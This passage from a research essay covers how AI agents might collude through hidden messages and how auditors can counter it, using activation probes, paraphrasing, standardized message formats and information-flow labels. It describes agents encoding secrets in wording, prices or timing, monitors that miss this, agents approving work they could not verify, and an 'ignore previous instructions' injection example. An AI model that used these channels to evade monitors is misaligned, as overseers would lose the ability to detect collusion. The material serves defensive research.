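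The buyer and the supplier in the delivery example have no common goal to measure against, since the supplier gains from a higher price at the buyer's expense. The buyer can still compare the prices its agent obtains with those that similar buyers pay. But a high price could be due to bad negotiating just as well as to hidden messages.

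## Looking for collusion in the models' internal states

An auditor with access to the models can examine the numbers they compute while writing, as well as the agents' messages and actions. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) shows why these numbers might help. It compares two versions of a model that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so the same denial was a lie from that version and true from the other. The text could not reveal which version was lying, but a classifier using the models' internal numbers separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

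### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), each list has 5,120 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes to detect collusion. They ran discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, recorded each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages, and labelled each record "colluder" or "honest". They then rescaled the activations so that each number had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A standard method called logistic regression found the weights that best separated the two groups. If an agent's rescaled activations are *z*₁,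 …, *z*ₙ and the weights are *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, its score is

*s* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token and training produced the weights 0.8 and 0.6. An agent with activations of 2 and 1 would score 2.2, and an agent with activations of 0 and −0.5 would score −0.3. The higher score means that the first agent's activations look more like those of the colluders in the training data.

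The activations at the last token depend on all the text before it, including the agent's private instructions, so a probe on them can detect information about far more than the last word.

Probes also add little computation, because they reuse activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe spotted requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a language model did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

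### When nobody knows who is colluding

An auditor with a score for each agent still has to decide whether any agents are colluding. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and eight agents can form 247. The auditor doesn't know which group to suspect or how much collusion raises the scores. Rose and colleagues note that no known test is best in every case.

One of their methods, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score, which works well if a single agent stands out. Another, Deception Split, takes the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest. If four agents score 2.2, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.3, Peak Suspicion gives 2.2 and Deception Split gives 2.1. If an unusual topic raised every agent's score by 1, Peak Suspicion would rise to 3.2, but Deception Split would stay at 2.1.

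Deception Split assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, avoid this assumption with a formula adapted from methods for finding unusual clusters on a map. For a group of *k* agents out of *n*, they calculate

*S* = (average score inside the group − average score outside it) / √(1/*k* + 1/(*n* − *k*)).

The denominator adjusts for the greater chance variation in an average of few scores. In the example, the best groups of one, two and three agents get 1.44, 2.1 and 1.44 respectively, so the formula selects the top two agents. The auditor doesn't have to try every group, because the best group of any size always consists of the highest scorers.

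Two other methods from Rose and colleagues use the full activations. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are, on the theory that encoding or decoding a signal changes how an agent processes the shared text. Sorted Concatenation sorts all the agents' activations by probe score, joins them, and trains a second classifier on the result.

### Committees and card counters

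Rose and colleagues tested these methods on NARCBench, a benchmark they built. Its training material has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields. In each, four agents discuss two options for three rounds and then vote. Each scenario has an honest run and a collusion run, in which two agents have instructions to push the worse option and can first confer in private. In one scenario, a hospital committee must decide who gets a liver, and the colluders favour the patient preferred by the hospital's largest benefactor. The researchers kept only the 36 of 50 collusion runs in which both colluders voted for their target and showed some sign of coordinating.

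They then applied the probes, without retraining, to blackjack and six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code and recommending shares. In blackjack, one player counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner when the remaining cards favour the players, and the partner adjusts its bets. Two honest players sit at the same table. Each colluding pair invents a new code in private before the game. For example, one pair agreed that a complaint about the weather meant the partner should sit out.

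The partners often failed to use the signals. The correlation between the partner's bets and the card count averaged 0.42 over 20 games, and in one game it was −0.88. Rose and colleagues kept all 20 games because the players were still trying to carry out the scheme. The test therefore shows whether a probe can detect attempts at hidden conversation, including failed ones.

The table shows AUROC for four open-weight models.

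| Model | Best method, six other tasks | Best method, blackjack | Worst method, blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

(GPT-OSS-20B produced no usable collusion in three of the six other tasks, so its 0.72 covers only the remaining three.)

The best-method figures somewhat overstate how well an auditor would do, because an auditor has to choose a method before seeing the results. On blackjack, Sorted Concatenation scored 1.00 with three of the models but 0.77 with GPT-OSS-20B. Activation Alignment scored 0.99 with GPT-OSS-20B but 0.76 with DeepSeek-R1. There were also only 20 honest games per model, so even zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

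Collusion was harder to detect in larger groups on tasks other than blackjack. With eight agents, all five detection methods still scored above 0.99 on blackjack, but the best score on the other tasks was between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many agents colluded.

### Models that read the table talk

Rose and colleagues also asked two language models to judge the blackjack games from the public conversation, varying how much they told each judge.

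| What the judge had | Qwen3-32B: collusive games flagged | Qwen3-32B: honest games flagged | Claude Sonnet 5: collusive games flagged | Claude Sonnet 5: honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to look for anything suspicious | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A description of the card-counting threat | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| The description and examples of card-counting games | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
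| Examples from the committee task | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

When Sonnet judged the games without guidance, it flagged every one. Once it had seen examples of card counting, it classified all 40 correctly. The conversations must therefore have contained visible evidence, so these agents were hiding their messages far less well than the theorems allow. The University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* quotes Carissa Cullen, who co-leads the project, as saying that Sonnet "did not produce useful results", which is fair only for the judge with no guidance.

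The probes had the advantage of needing no blackjack examples. Given the same committee material the probes were trained on, Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 collusive games. This comparison favours the probes if they were actually detecting collusion.

### Collusion that nobody requested

In NARCBench, the researchers tell the colluders to collude. Agents that gradually adopt a convention because it earns a reward get no such instruction, so Rose and colleagues also tried the probes in a setting designed by Shi and colleagues. Two agents check each other's work over ten rounds, but a bug in the character count stops them from sending enough text to verify it properly, and some approve the work anyway.

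Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. In the agents' written justifications and reflections, Sonnet found the coordination stated openly in only two of those rounds. Without retraining, Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.728 and Activation Alignment 0.638, while the other three methods did no better than chance.

It isn't clear how much of this was a failure of the probes. Rose and colleagues say that the agents may simply have shown poor judgement, in which case there was no collusion to find. Mohsin and Rahman tried their own probe on episodes that Shi and colleagues released, and it scored 0.50. A simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89 on the same episodes, because the agents discussed their collusion openly in the channel.

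### Agents that were told to collude and refused

Mohsin and Rahman found a basic problem with the NARCBench tests. Every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it.

As a precaution, Rose and colleagues put the instruction only in the colluders' system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of an agent's context) and gave all four agents identical prompts for the final stage. But the system prompt still affects the activations at the last token. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents. It scored near chance, as expected, but this check could not reveal the problem because neither half had received the instruction.

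Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that refuse to collude. These agents received the same instruction and invitation to talk privately as the colluders, plus a note saying they had decided not to go along. They ran 2,500 committee episodes of various kinds with Qwen3-14B, using NARCBench's scenarios. The published probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, which is no better than guessing.

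A different kind of detector, from *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), had the same weakness. It flags agents whose activations are far from the average for normal agents. When Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it, their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 76% of agents that had a private channel and an honest reason to use it.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe, with refusers and other innocent look-alikes among its honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But it could have done this by detecting the instruction and checking for the note about refusing. To test this, they deleted the instruction and the private messages from the context and had the model process the same public messages again, and the AUROC fell to 0.61. In similar tests on a code-review task and with two other models, it fell from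 about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80.

Some of the drop could be due to the deletion itself, which gives the probe inputs unlike any in its training data. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the probe's results also varied with the colluders' behavior when the instruction was still in the context. The probe flagged 59% of the episodes in which the colluders made no private deal and didn't vote for the target, compared with 90% of those in which they acted.

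Neither team tested blackjack players who received the card counters' instructions but played honestly. The instructions were in the card counters' context when Rose and colleagues recorded the activations, so the scores of 0.99 to 1.00 may partly or mostly reflect those instructions. Including honest players who received the same instructions would help settle this.

### Votes and silent colluders

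Mohsin and Rahman describe two other ways a test can make a monitor look better than it is. One is to score an episode after the vote. If successful collusion means that every colluder voted for the target, the votes reveal the answer. A rule that flagged any episode containing a vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 without using a model, but it caught nothing before the vote. The AUROC of language-model judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote.

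The remedy is to score every attempt, including failed ones, before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman say NARCBench's committee task has this flaw, but Rose and colleagues are inconsistent about when they measured activations. In one passage they say they averaged activations over the three discussion rounds, and in another they say they recorded them at the final stage. Blackjack has no vote, so this objection doesn't apply to it in the same form.

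The other problem is with comparisons to monitors that read the transcript. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so the transcript contained little evidence of collusion. To estimate how well any reader could do, Mohsin and Rahman had a model label which option each message supported, then gave a classifier every agent's position in every round. The classifier caught 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while their stronger probe caught 86%. They conclude that the text monitors did worse mainly because the public record contained so little evidence.

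The general point is sound, but 5% is not a ceiling. An ordinary text classifier in the same study caught 20% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate, and the best language-model judge caught 25%. Both could use wording as well as positions, which is crucial for detecting hidden messages because the signal may be in the wording of a remark that supports neither option.

### What is left of the decision

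Probes do seem to detect something besides the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction to collude but added that the choice was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 colluded and 560 refused. A probe trained on clear cases from both groups can't rely on the instruction, because every agent received it. They tested it on the original colluders and refusers, again with the instruction deleted. It scored 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe.

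That is modest evidence that the activations reflect the agent's decision. Colluders and refusers also write different things, so the probe may be responding partly to their arguments. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed to work together in private, which suggests that it detects agreement more than secrecy.

In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the model's weights. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed, and another on the replies of agents that had coordinated honestly. They then ran both copies in ten new scenarios where no prompt mentioned collusion. In a pilot, the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time and the second never did. The probe trained on instructed colluders distinguished the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and with 0.991 on messages written before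 any of the colluding agents had argued for the target in public.

This result shows that the probe detects more than an instruction in the prompt. But it may have detected some other effect of fine-tuning on colluders' replies, such as a stylistic habit. The fine-tuned agents had also learned something closer to coordinated sabotage than to collusion with a motive.

The researchers also removed the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while the colluders were writing. This reduced the success rate of collusion from 41% to 26%, whereas removing a random direction didn't reduce it. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that probes mostly detect an active goal that the agent hasn't rejected, and that the decision to act accounts for a smaller part of the signal. This explanation fits their results, but they say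 they haven't tested it directly.

### Why a high AUROC can hide a weak alarm

The best version of the probe trained on free choices had an AUROC of 0.91 on the committee task. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 45% of attempts, and at 0.1% it caught 24%.

These figures are compatible because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases overall, while the alarm threshold depends on the few honest cases with the highest scores. If an auditor has 100 honest dialogues, and every collusive dialogue scores higher than 90 of them but lower than the other ten, the AUROC is 0.90. But to limit false alarms to one in 100, the auditor has to set the threshold above nine of those ten, which is too high to catch any of the collusive dialogues.

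Real scores are usually less extreme. If honest and collusive scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 catches about 37% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate. Rose and colleagues found a similar rate with Llama-3.1-70B on the six other tasks, where Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught 38%. Under the same assumption, catching 90% would require an AUROC of about 0.995. Since hidden conversations are probably rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high.

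An auditor also has to control the false-alarm rate. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their stronger probe from committees to code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5%. Moving it from code review to committees produced 4%. In the test with the goal in the weights, that probe flagged every run with colluding agents but also at least 21% of the honest runs. An auditor with enough honest dialogues from the new task can use them to reset the threshold. Recall also falls when agents know about the monitor and try to evade it.

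### Who can look inside

All these experiments assume that the auditor can see every agent's activations. Ghanem argues that this rules out using probes when the agents belong to different companies, because no company can look inside another's models. Rose and colleagues list cases where the assumption is realistic, such as when a company runs all the agents itself or a developer tests its models before release.

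In the delivery example, the buyer's options depend on which model its agent uses. The buyer can probe its own agent if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers and controls the software that serves the model. This takes some engineering because the software processes many requests together and rearranges them at every step, so a monitor has to track which activations belong to which conversation (*Undercurrent*, 2026). *Undercurrent* describes a tool that handles this, but users must supply their own trained probes.

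If the buyer rents a closed model, only the provider can probe it. Kramár and colleagues report that Google already runs probes on Gemini to catch users seeking help with cyberattacks. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which could be a problem in a long negotiation. A provider that hosted both the buyer's and the supplier's agents could in principle probe both, if both customers agreed.

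Probing one side may be enough, since the buyer mainly wants to know whether its own agent is leaking. But methods that compare agents, such as Deception Split and Activation Alignment, need data from more than one agent. They also work best when the agents run on the same model, because activations from different models aren't directly comparable. Xu and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each model for this reason. With data from only its own agent, the buyer would have to rely on that agent's score. Mohsin and Rahman found that a lone colluder was the hardest to detect, although the one they tested had no partner.

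The buyer can also read its own agent's instructions, so if the buyer wrote them, a probe that mainly detects an instruction to collude adds little. Mohsin and Rahman argue that such a probe is useful when the monitor can't see where the goal came from, for instance because an attacker slipped it into the agent's input or the agent acquired it during fine-tuning. The supplier could offer to share the scores from a probe on its own agent, but the buyer would have to trust that they were accurate.

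## Rewriting or restricting the messages

If the buyer can change messages before they arrive, it doesn't have to rely on the supplier's probes or any other detector. Suppose a program between the two agents replaces both "Tuesday works" and "Tuesday is fine" with "Delivery: Tuesday". The supplier's agent then reads the same text whatever the buyer's limit is.

Rewriting removes hidden information only when the program turns different originals into the same text. A program that always turned "works" into "is good" and "is fine" into "suits us" would change every message and still pass on the whole bit carried by the sender's choice between "works" and "is fine". If the program can produce only *K* different texts, the receiver learns at most log₂ *K* bits from each one, which is the entropy ceiling applied to the rewritten text.

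Some features of a message can be removed without harm because ordinary communication doesn't need them. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, hid messages in 104 answers using invisible formatting characters. Deleting those characters stopped all 104 messages and left the visible text unchanged. Messages hidden in wording are usually harder to remove because the same words also serve the ordinary conversation.

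### What paraphrasing removes

A paraphraser is usually a language model that rewords each message. It can destroy signals hidden in synonyms, word lengths or first letters, because the receiver no longer sees the words the sender picked.

Dimgba and Williams also hid messages in the same answers by choosing between synonyms and, separately, by steering the model's choice of tokens. They then had a small language model rewrite everything in one version, and only what a detector flagged in two others. In the table, a message counts as stopped if the receiver couldn't recover it in full.

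| When the system rewrites | Synonym messages stopped | Token-choice messages stopped | Ordinary answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flags the text | 72 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| When a cautious detector flags the text | 1 of 104 | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriting was equally good in all three rows, but the cautious detector missed nearly all the synonym messages, so they never reached the rewriter. An operator that rewrites only suspicious messages still depends on detection, which rewriting was supposed to avoid. Rewriting every message makes more sense, provided it does little damage to honest ones.

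These results probably overstate how well paraphrasing works, because the codes were fixed and the synonym messages were only one to four bits long. Senders that could switch to another ready-made method after a failure got somewhat more through, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Dineen and colleagues tested paraphrasing on codes that agents had developed themselves. In their security task, a separate copy of GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the final updates from ten games. The receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%, where guessing would give 25%. However, pairs that learned with the rewriting from the start could still communicate, but less accurately than matched pairs without it. Mathew and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing did not fully prevent the hidden signalling that emerged in their agents.

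### What paraphrasing leaves

A good paraphraser keeps the meaning, so it also keeps any signal hidden in the meaning. Suppose the supplier's agent confirms a delivery and can include or omit each of five true remarks, about parking, packaging, the driver's phone number and so on. That gives 32 combinations, which can carry up to 5 bits. A faithful paraphrase will contain the same remarks, and it may also keep their order and emphasis, since both can matter to an honest reader.

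Motwani and colleagues made this limit precise. As Pandey and colleagues summarize it, the information left after ideal paraphrasing is at most the message's semantic entropy, which measures how unpredictable the meaning is, regardless of wording. In the earlier example of an agent with four equally likely answers and eight wordings for each, ideal paraphrasing would cut the capacity from 5 bits to 2. An auditor could go further and edit the content, by always listing remarks in alphabetical order or by deleting those the receiver doesn't need.

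Real paraphrasers also change meanings by mistake. Dineen and colleagues found that 45 of the 160 rewritten updates described logs as under active review when the originals had described them as available or awaiting review. A customer who read that somebody was already examining the logs might reasonably do nothing. These errors don't fully account for the drop in accuracy. In 28 cases where both versions stated the same supported facts, the receiver answered correctly all 28 times with the original update but only 12 times with the rewritten one.

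Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to make hidden content readable instead of destroying it. They rewarded the paraphraser for closing the steganographic gap and penalised it when the receiver's answer changed. On the coin-flip notes with codewords such as "Sun" and "Moon", the gap almost disappeared because the comparison agent could now use the notes, while the receiver did as well as before. This suits an auditor who wants to know what the agents are saying. But the training needs a receiver that understands the code and a task that reveals the code's use, and the buyer often has neither.

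### One standard message for each decision

Pandey and colleagues propose a stricter method that replaces each message with a standard form of the decision it conveys. They tried it on the incident reports from their monitoring experiment. Each incident belongs to one of 16 routes, one for each combination of four kinds of fault and four levels of severity. The sender writes the kind of fault, the severity and a short summary. The receiver is a simple program that reads the first two items and picks the matching route, or rejects the message if it can't find them.

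The restricted interface runs the same reading program before the message reaches the receiver. It works out the route, discards the sender's text, and passes on either one fixed message for that route or "REJECT". The receiver can get only 17 different messages, however many ways the sender can describe a severe fault.

The receiver makes the same decisions because it used only the kind of fault and the severity, and the standard message states both. If the sender named the wrong route, the standard message names the same one. The decision was the same before and after the replacement for all 57,344 messages the researchers checked.

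The receiver's success in recovering the private bit fell from 100% to 49.95%, which is no better than guessing. The interface also removed accidental leaks, such as an honest summary that mentioned the night shift.

#### Why only mistakes can leak

Limiting the sender to 17 possible messages isn't enough by itself, because choosing one can convey up to 4.1 bits, and a sender that ignored the incident could use all of them for secrets. The protection comes from the task, which gives each incident one correct route. A sender that always names that route has no choice left, so its messages reveal nothing else about the incident.

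A sender can therefore leak only by naming a wrong route. Let ε be the share of incidents it gets wrong, and suppose the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route. The error rates for the two values of the bit average ε, so neither can be more than 2ε. The messages sent for a 0 and those sent for a 1 then differ in at most a fraction 2ε of cases, and for a fair bit that fraction also limits the information in bits:

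leak ≤ 2ε.

In the test, the sender got 115 of 8,192 incidents wrong, or 1.40%, so the leak was at most 0.028 bits per message. Even someone who knew the correct route and used the best possible decoding could have guessed the bit correctly at most 51.4% of the time. The 0.028-bit limit is somewhat loose, because a sender that made all its mistakes when the bit was 1 would have an error rate of 2.8% for those incidents and zero for the others, and would leak about 0.014 bits per message.

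The 2ε limit holds even if the agents share a key. When the sender names the correct route, the message is the same whatever the key and the private bit are, so the receiver can't learn the bit from it.

A sender has to make more routing errors to leak more information. The auditor can't see how much a message leaks, but it can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of routes against the incidents.

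#### When several answers are right

The limit is much less useful where the task allows a choice. If Tuesday and Wednesday suit the buyer equally well, its agent can signal one bit by picking one of them, and a form with only a delivery date would still transmit the bit. The auditor could close this gap by requiring the agent to always take the earliest acceptable date, as long as somebody can check which dates were acceptable.

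Prices leave more room for hidden messages, as Lampson's example of the bill showed. An offer between $9,000 and $10,999.99 has 200,000 possible values in cents, so it can carry up to 17.6 bits. If the form accepts only multiples of $100, the offer has 20 possible values and can carry up to 4.3 bits, but the buyer can't make offers as precise.

The converter must also be trustworthy, and the receiver must not see the original text. Standard messages still reveal when the agent sent them, so an auditor worried about timing signals would have to release messages on a schedule, which slows the conversation down.

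### A form for a whole conversation

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted format for extended conversations about travel, insurance and property. A language model first turns the outside agent's free text into fields such as room type and price per night. An ordinary program then checks every field and deletes anything the format doesn't allow. The program also replaces names with labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the user's assistant as "hotel_3".

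The format was meant to stop outside agents from manipulating the assistant or coaxing private data out of it, and it was not tested against hidden codes. Together with a second filter that made the user's data less detailed, it cut successful manipulation of GPT-5 from about 60% of attempts to 3%. The assistants still did their jobs. In the privacy tests for travel planning, GPT-5 covered 95.6% of the required goals with the filters and 96.6% without them. With the filters, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 95.2% to 98.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.5% to 86.7%.

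A format like this would need changes before it could prevent hidden conversations. It converts only incoming messages, so the user's own assistant can still word its replies freely. It also has between 112 and 217 fields, depending on the subject. If a sender could choose whether to fill in just 20 of them, it could hide up to 20 bits in those choices. An auditor concerned about codes would want fewer optional fields and a rule for when to use each one.

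### Controlling where confidential data may go

The buyer could also withhold its limit from any agent that writes to the supplier. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and checking them before any data leaves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, one such system for agents.

One kind of label lists who may read a piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose the buyer and its accountant may read the price limit, while the buyer, the supplier and the carrier may read the delivery address. If an agent has both in its context, the label on anything it writes lists only the buyer. An ordinary program checks the recipient against this label and blocks any such message to the supplier.

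The program labels each message by which agent wrote it and what that agent had already read, whatever the wording. "Tuesday works" and "our limit is $10,400" get the same label if the same agent wrote them after reading the limit, so disguising the secret doesn't help. But the rule would also block a "Tuesday works" that hides nothing. Applied strictly, it stops an agent that knows the limit from writing to the supplier at all.

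FIDES loosens this by storing sensitive data where the main model can't see it. The main model can pass the data on by name or have a separate, isolated model answer a question about it. The system also restricts the answer to yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, or free text, each of which can carry more information than the last. A policy could allow a yes-or-no answer to influence a message but block free text. The buyer's agent could then ask whether $9,500 is within the limit without learning the limit.

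If the limit is a whole number of dollars from $9,000 to $10,999, the answers to 11 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. The buyer therefore has to restrict how many questions its agent can ask as well as the form of each answer.

Other gaps matter more when the agent itself may be colluding. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES mainly against outsiders who plant instructions in emails or web pages, and they assume the agent's own model is trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on their work, makes the same assumption. FIDES blocks direct copying of labelled data, but an agent can still reveal something through which tools it uses or in what order, and the guarantee doesn't cover timing. Closing these gaps would largely mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret, which Costa and colleagues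 consider too restrictive.

Labels also reduce how many tasks agents can finish. Costa and colleagues measured this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 97 tasks. The table shows the share completed without an attack.

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
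| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the rules enforced, none of the planted instructions succeeded. FIDES recovered part of the lost work in three of the four areas, and did better with a stronger model. In travel, its completion rate rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1. These figures are only a rough guide to how much work would be lost by protecting secrets, since many of the banking failures came from rules about untrusted files.

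### What free language is worth

Agents need free language most when nobody can say in advance what information will matter. For example, a machine might fail if, and only if, exactly one of its two parts is new, and each agent might know the age of one part. If each part is equally likely to be new or old, each agent alone puts the chance of failure at 50%. With a form that accepts only probabilities, they would tell each other "50%" and learn nothing, although telling each other "new" or "old" would let them work out whether the machine will fail. A field for each part's age would also work, but the designer would have to know to include it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) uses "sufficiency" for the requirement that a format preserve the information needed for the joint prediction.

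Explanations pose the same difficulty. A supplier's agent can report a late parcel with a code from a list of ten reasons. But if a customs officer has questioned one item on the invoice, the buyer needs to know which item and what the officer asked for. The code "other" would be safe, but it would leave out both details.

But agents don't always work better with free language. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave the two agents in each pair different parts of the evidence needed to answer a question. Some pairs talked freely, while others had to mark each message as a request, a piece of evidence or a final answer. Marking the messages raised the average score for all five models tested. With GPT-5-nano, the score rose from 43.4 to 49.7 out of 100, while the agents' messages shrank from 567 tokens to 155. At 0.26 bits per token, the low figure for chat models given earlier, that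 would reduce the room for hidden information from about 147 bits to 40. The marked messages could still contain sentences, so agents could still hide some information in them.

Scheduling benefited even more. Five agents with private calendars had to find a 20-minute slot that suited everyone. DeepSeek-v3.2 agents succeeded 38% of the time when they kept structured notes, and adding fixed stages for searching, proposing and voting raised this to 63%. *CypherMAS* (2026), which tested how reliably agents route messages through a network, found a less consistent pattern. Compared with strict tool-based messages, free text raised the average success rate of seven models and lowered that of four.

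Even bargaining can work without conversation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) removed verbal messages from supply-chain negotiations, which changed how the agents reached deals but not the main pattern of results. The effect on who got the better deal varied between models, and some sellers did better when they could talk. Haggling over a price may therefore need less language than people expect, but agents can't propose a new term, such as a discount for early collection, through a form that has no field for it.

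A fixed format is most practical when the exchange happens often, the receiver needs only a few known facts, and somebody can check the answer. Incident routing, order tracking, stock checks and appointment booking mostly fit this description, but contract disputes, fault-finding and research don't. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that a general search assistant can't work with a restricted language because its job is to read whatever is on the web.

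Many jobs contain both kinds of exchange, so a buyer could give each kind to a separate agent. One agent has the price limit and can send the supplier only offers in a fixed form. The other can discuss the customs problem freely but never sees the limit or the first agent's notes. The second agent could still leak any information it has, so the buyer has to decide how much information about its business that agent needs to resolve the customs problem.

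## How much harm a small hidden signal can do

Even a strict message format can leak a little information. The standard messages that Pandey and colleagues tested could leak up to 0.028 bits each, so a sender would need at least 36 of them to pass one bit. Whether that leak is acceptable to the buyer depends on which bit the sender chooses. Schroeder de Witt develops this point in the strategic confinement problem, a version of Lampson's confinement problem in which the program that holds the data and the owner who wants it are both capable agents.

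### Why a limit on bits may not limit harm

The argument has three premises:

1. Useful communication always leaves some room for a hidden signal.
2. Capable agents can choose what to use that room for.
3. Some single facts do most of the damage if they get out.

If all three conditions hold, two agents that can leak only a few bits can use them to convey the most damaging fact available. Strictly limiting the number of leaked bits therefore doesn't guarantee that the harm will be small.

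A useful channel can leak nothing if the task has one right answer and the sender always gives it, as in an error-free version of incident routing. Schroeder de Witt therefore states the first premise too strongly in writing that an operator can't cut the leak to zero while the channel remains useful. The premise is much safer for most negotiations, because they have several acceptable answers.

The second premise separates agents from the service in Lampson's story. An ordinary program that leaks data does not judge whether a customer's credit score is more useful than an arbitrary fragment of the customer's file. An agent can work out which fact matters, and common knowledge lets its partner do the same. Schroeder de Witt argues that this differs from ordinary data compression because the older theory already allowed for any code, however clever, but not for agents that decide what to send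 based on its consequences.

A signal can also do harm without revealing a secret. Suppose two suppliers' agents both know how to rig an auction and only have to decide whether to do it this week. One bit is enough to coordinate that decision, however elaborate the plan. Schroeder de Witt traces this idea to the economist Robert Aumann, who showed in 1974 how small private signals can coordinate the players in a game.

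### One bit out of 4,000

Suppose the buyer's agent can read a financial record of 4,000 bits, about 500 characters of plain text, and the buyer has limited hidden information to 0.01 bits per message. After 100 messages, the agent has leaked at most 1 bit, or 0.025% of the record. But the supplier can learn from one bit whether the buyer is likely to default on its debts. The supplier might then demand cash in advance, and a buyer that is short of cash might not survive if its other suppliers did the same.

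At two messages a week, 100 messages take about a year, which is not long for a business relationship. Certainty requires at least 100 messages if half of buyers are likely to default. If only one buyer in ten is likely to default, the answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits and the minimum falls to 47 messages.

The supplier doesn't need certainty to act. A sender leaks about 0.01 bits per message if its choice between two equally common wordings matches the hidden answer 56% of the time. A receiver that goes with the majority will be right about 72% of the time after 25 messages, 88% after 100 and 99% after 400. (If the agents also share a key, each choice will still look like a fair coin toss to an auditor.)

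Security researchers noticed long ago that a rate is a poor measure of a short leak. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a channel that takes one unit of time to send its first bit, two for the second, four for the third and so on. Its capacity is zero because its long-run average rate falls to zero, yet it delivers four bits without error in the first 15 units of time. Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion", under which a designer states how many bits may leak, how quickly and how accurately. For the buyer, one bit within a year at 88% accuracy would be too much. Schroeder de Witt adds that agents can choose the short message themselves, so the designer may not know which message to worry about.

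### When limiting leaks does limit harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which restores the link between leakage and harm:

- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact.

These conditions are easiest to test on a secret whose value is spread across the whole record. Suppose the buyer is protecting a machine design that takes up a million bits and is useless to a rival unless nearly complete. A sender that leaked arbitrary fragments would give away only one of those bits over 100 messages. A strategic sender could do little more damage, because no fragment is worth much more than any other. For the same reason, the agents would gain almost nothing from agreeing on which fragment to send. The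 capacity condition holds easily, because leaking the whole design would take 100 million messages. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary capacity limits work in cases like this.

Few real secrets are so evenly spread, however. The same design file might show that the machine doesn't work yet, and the rival could learn that from one bit. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* separates systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that only a continuous, high-rate leak can. The design file belongs in both groups, depending on what the rival wants to know.

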